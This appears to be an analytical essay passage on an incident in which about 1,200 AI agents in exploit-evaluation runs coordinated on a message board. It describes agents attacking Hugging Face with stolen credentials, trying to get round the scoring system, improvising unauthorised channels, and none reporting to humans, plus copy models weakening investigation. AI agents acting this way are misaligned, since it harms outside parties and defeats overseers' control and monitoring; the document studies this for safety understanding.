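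Most of the agents were copies of one model. Of the 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the message board, 1,074 came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and 122 from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95 per cent of the attackers were the research model and about 5 per cent were Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the two models as comparable in scale, but this does not establish whether they share a base model.

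By these figures, roughly 60 per cent of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 30 per cent of Sol's. Greater loyalty among the research model's copies may explain the difference, but OpenAI had also trained that model to persist at difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents, and either habit could explain it too. Sol's agents also used the board and shared in its discoveries, so cooperation extended across both models.

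### Who joined and who did not

The 1,200 agents that used the board were at most about 6 per cent of those OpenAI launched, so having the same weights was not enough to make an agent use it. The main thing these agents had in common was that they could not do their tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more often.

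Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others left what they were doing and joined in.

Wijk and colleagues do not directly explain why the other 500 agents stayed out, but their figures suggest that most weren't on the board at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, so at most about 53 could have joined from the start and did not. The other 450 or so must come from the remaining 663 agents, many of which had stopped running before the attack or arrived as it was ending. A large group of agents also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because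 something outside their control ended their runs.

Some agents did object. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and decided to avoid it. A second avoided steps that might have damaged the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as deceptive.

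More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. This is conformity, which also helps hold human gangs together but does not require attachment to the others.

### Loyalty, a shared task or training

Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasons 100 agents gave as they joined, during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

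| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the evaluation scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

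Almost all wanted something useful for their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, but the difference between 97 and 21 is so large that it would remain even if many of them were wrong.

Still, agents often helped when they gained nothing from it. They shared discoveries freely, passed on notes as their runs ended, and rarely traded favours explicitly. Some took part in tests that could end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, to gather information for the rest. The investigators saw no sign that agents deliberately left the common work to others.

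Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too soon. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a test would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The others would gain 3 passes on average, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than about 1.7 per cent (0.05 ÷ 3) of its own. If its chance of passing were 80 per cent, the threshold would be about 27 per cent. A sacrifice by an agent that expects to fail therefore shows only a little concern for the others.

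The transcripts fit this reasoning. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its "own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed a risky test of the scoring system later abandoned its own attempt because it judged the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

The agents seem to have identified one another by task more than by model. Many named themselves after their tasks, and they called an agent with the same task an "exact duplicate". The founder of the board gave its notes to a duplicate with a much larger budget, which then became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its authority came from the founder's notes, its large budget and its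 willingness to give orders, rather than from seniority or kinship.

Having the same weights seems to have helped the agents understand each other. They could follow messages that looked too short to make sense, which the investigators suggest may be because similar models on similar tasks already had much of the context. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. But similarity also made them repeat one another's work, as Hanson expected of copies with identical values. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and some agents overwrote what others had prepared.

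The agents also didn't rely on trust alone. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Others then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. Only the holder of a private key can produce its signature, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, but not who that agent was, and one agent acted on a signature it hadn't checked.

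Training probably explains much of the cooperation. OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through an official messaging tool. It later found that some had learned, in rare cases, to improvise other channels when the tool was missing, and training then rewarded this improvisation. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. This fits the earlier point that copies keep helping one another only if training rewards it.

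Training may also explain why the message board came back. On 6 July, OpenAI erased an older board while repairing the system that agents had used for it. Two days later, agents in the new tests were leaving messages again. They could not have read the old board, but they had been trained while such boards existed. Arresting every member of a clan would remove the people who remember how it works, but erasing a board would not remove a habit stored in the model's weights.

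In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall to less than one per cent of the earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The agents in July had neither. They may also have treated messages from other agents as orders, because the messages looked much like their usual assignments.

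### Why no agent reported the others

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered warning a human about what the others were doing. They found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning. One agent reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

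This silence resembles omertà only superficially. The agents had sworn no oath, nobody seems to have threatened them for speaking to humans, and the reasons the investigators list do not include protecting the other agents. The agents behaved more like office workers who notice fraud in another department and decide it is someone else's business.

None of the 1,196 agents made a report, but their decisions were not independent, because most had the same weights and they were reading the same messages. The incident may therefore count as only a handful of separate trials, and a model with slightly different training might have behaved quite differently. If the decisions had been independent, the absence of any report would have suggested that each agent had less than about a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting.

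The agents that refused to attack did end up sharing the fate of those that led the attack. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down work on the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, so fear of being shut down probably did not keep them quiet. If later models learn to expect such consequences, they will have a reason to stay silent that these agents apparently ignored.

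### Copies as investigators

Similarity also affects who can investigate an incident like this. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They had no specific evidence that Sol lied to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

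Two AI checkers that overlook the same problems can do as much damage as one that lies. Suppose one checker misses 10 per cent of the problems in a set of transcripts. If a second checker also misses 10 per cent but its mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. If the second is a copy that misses exactly the same problems, they still miss 10 per cent. If it repeats six in ten of the first checker's misses, they miss 6 per cent, which is better than one checker alone but far worse than the 1 per cent an investigator would expect from two independent ones.

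The agents on the board believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer, and they spent days trying to get round it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have passed with an answer they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. Because they were exchanging messages, it is hard to say how many made this mistake separately and how many copied it. Either way, having more than a thousand agents did little to protect the group from a wrong assumption that most of them shared.
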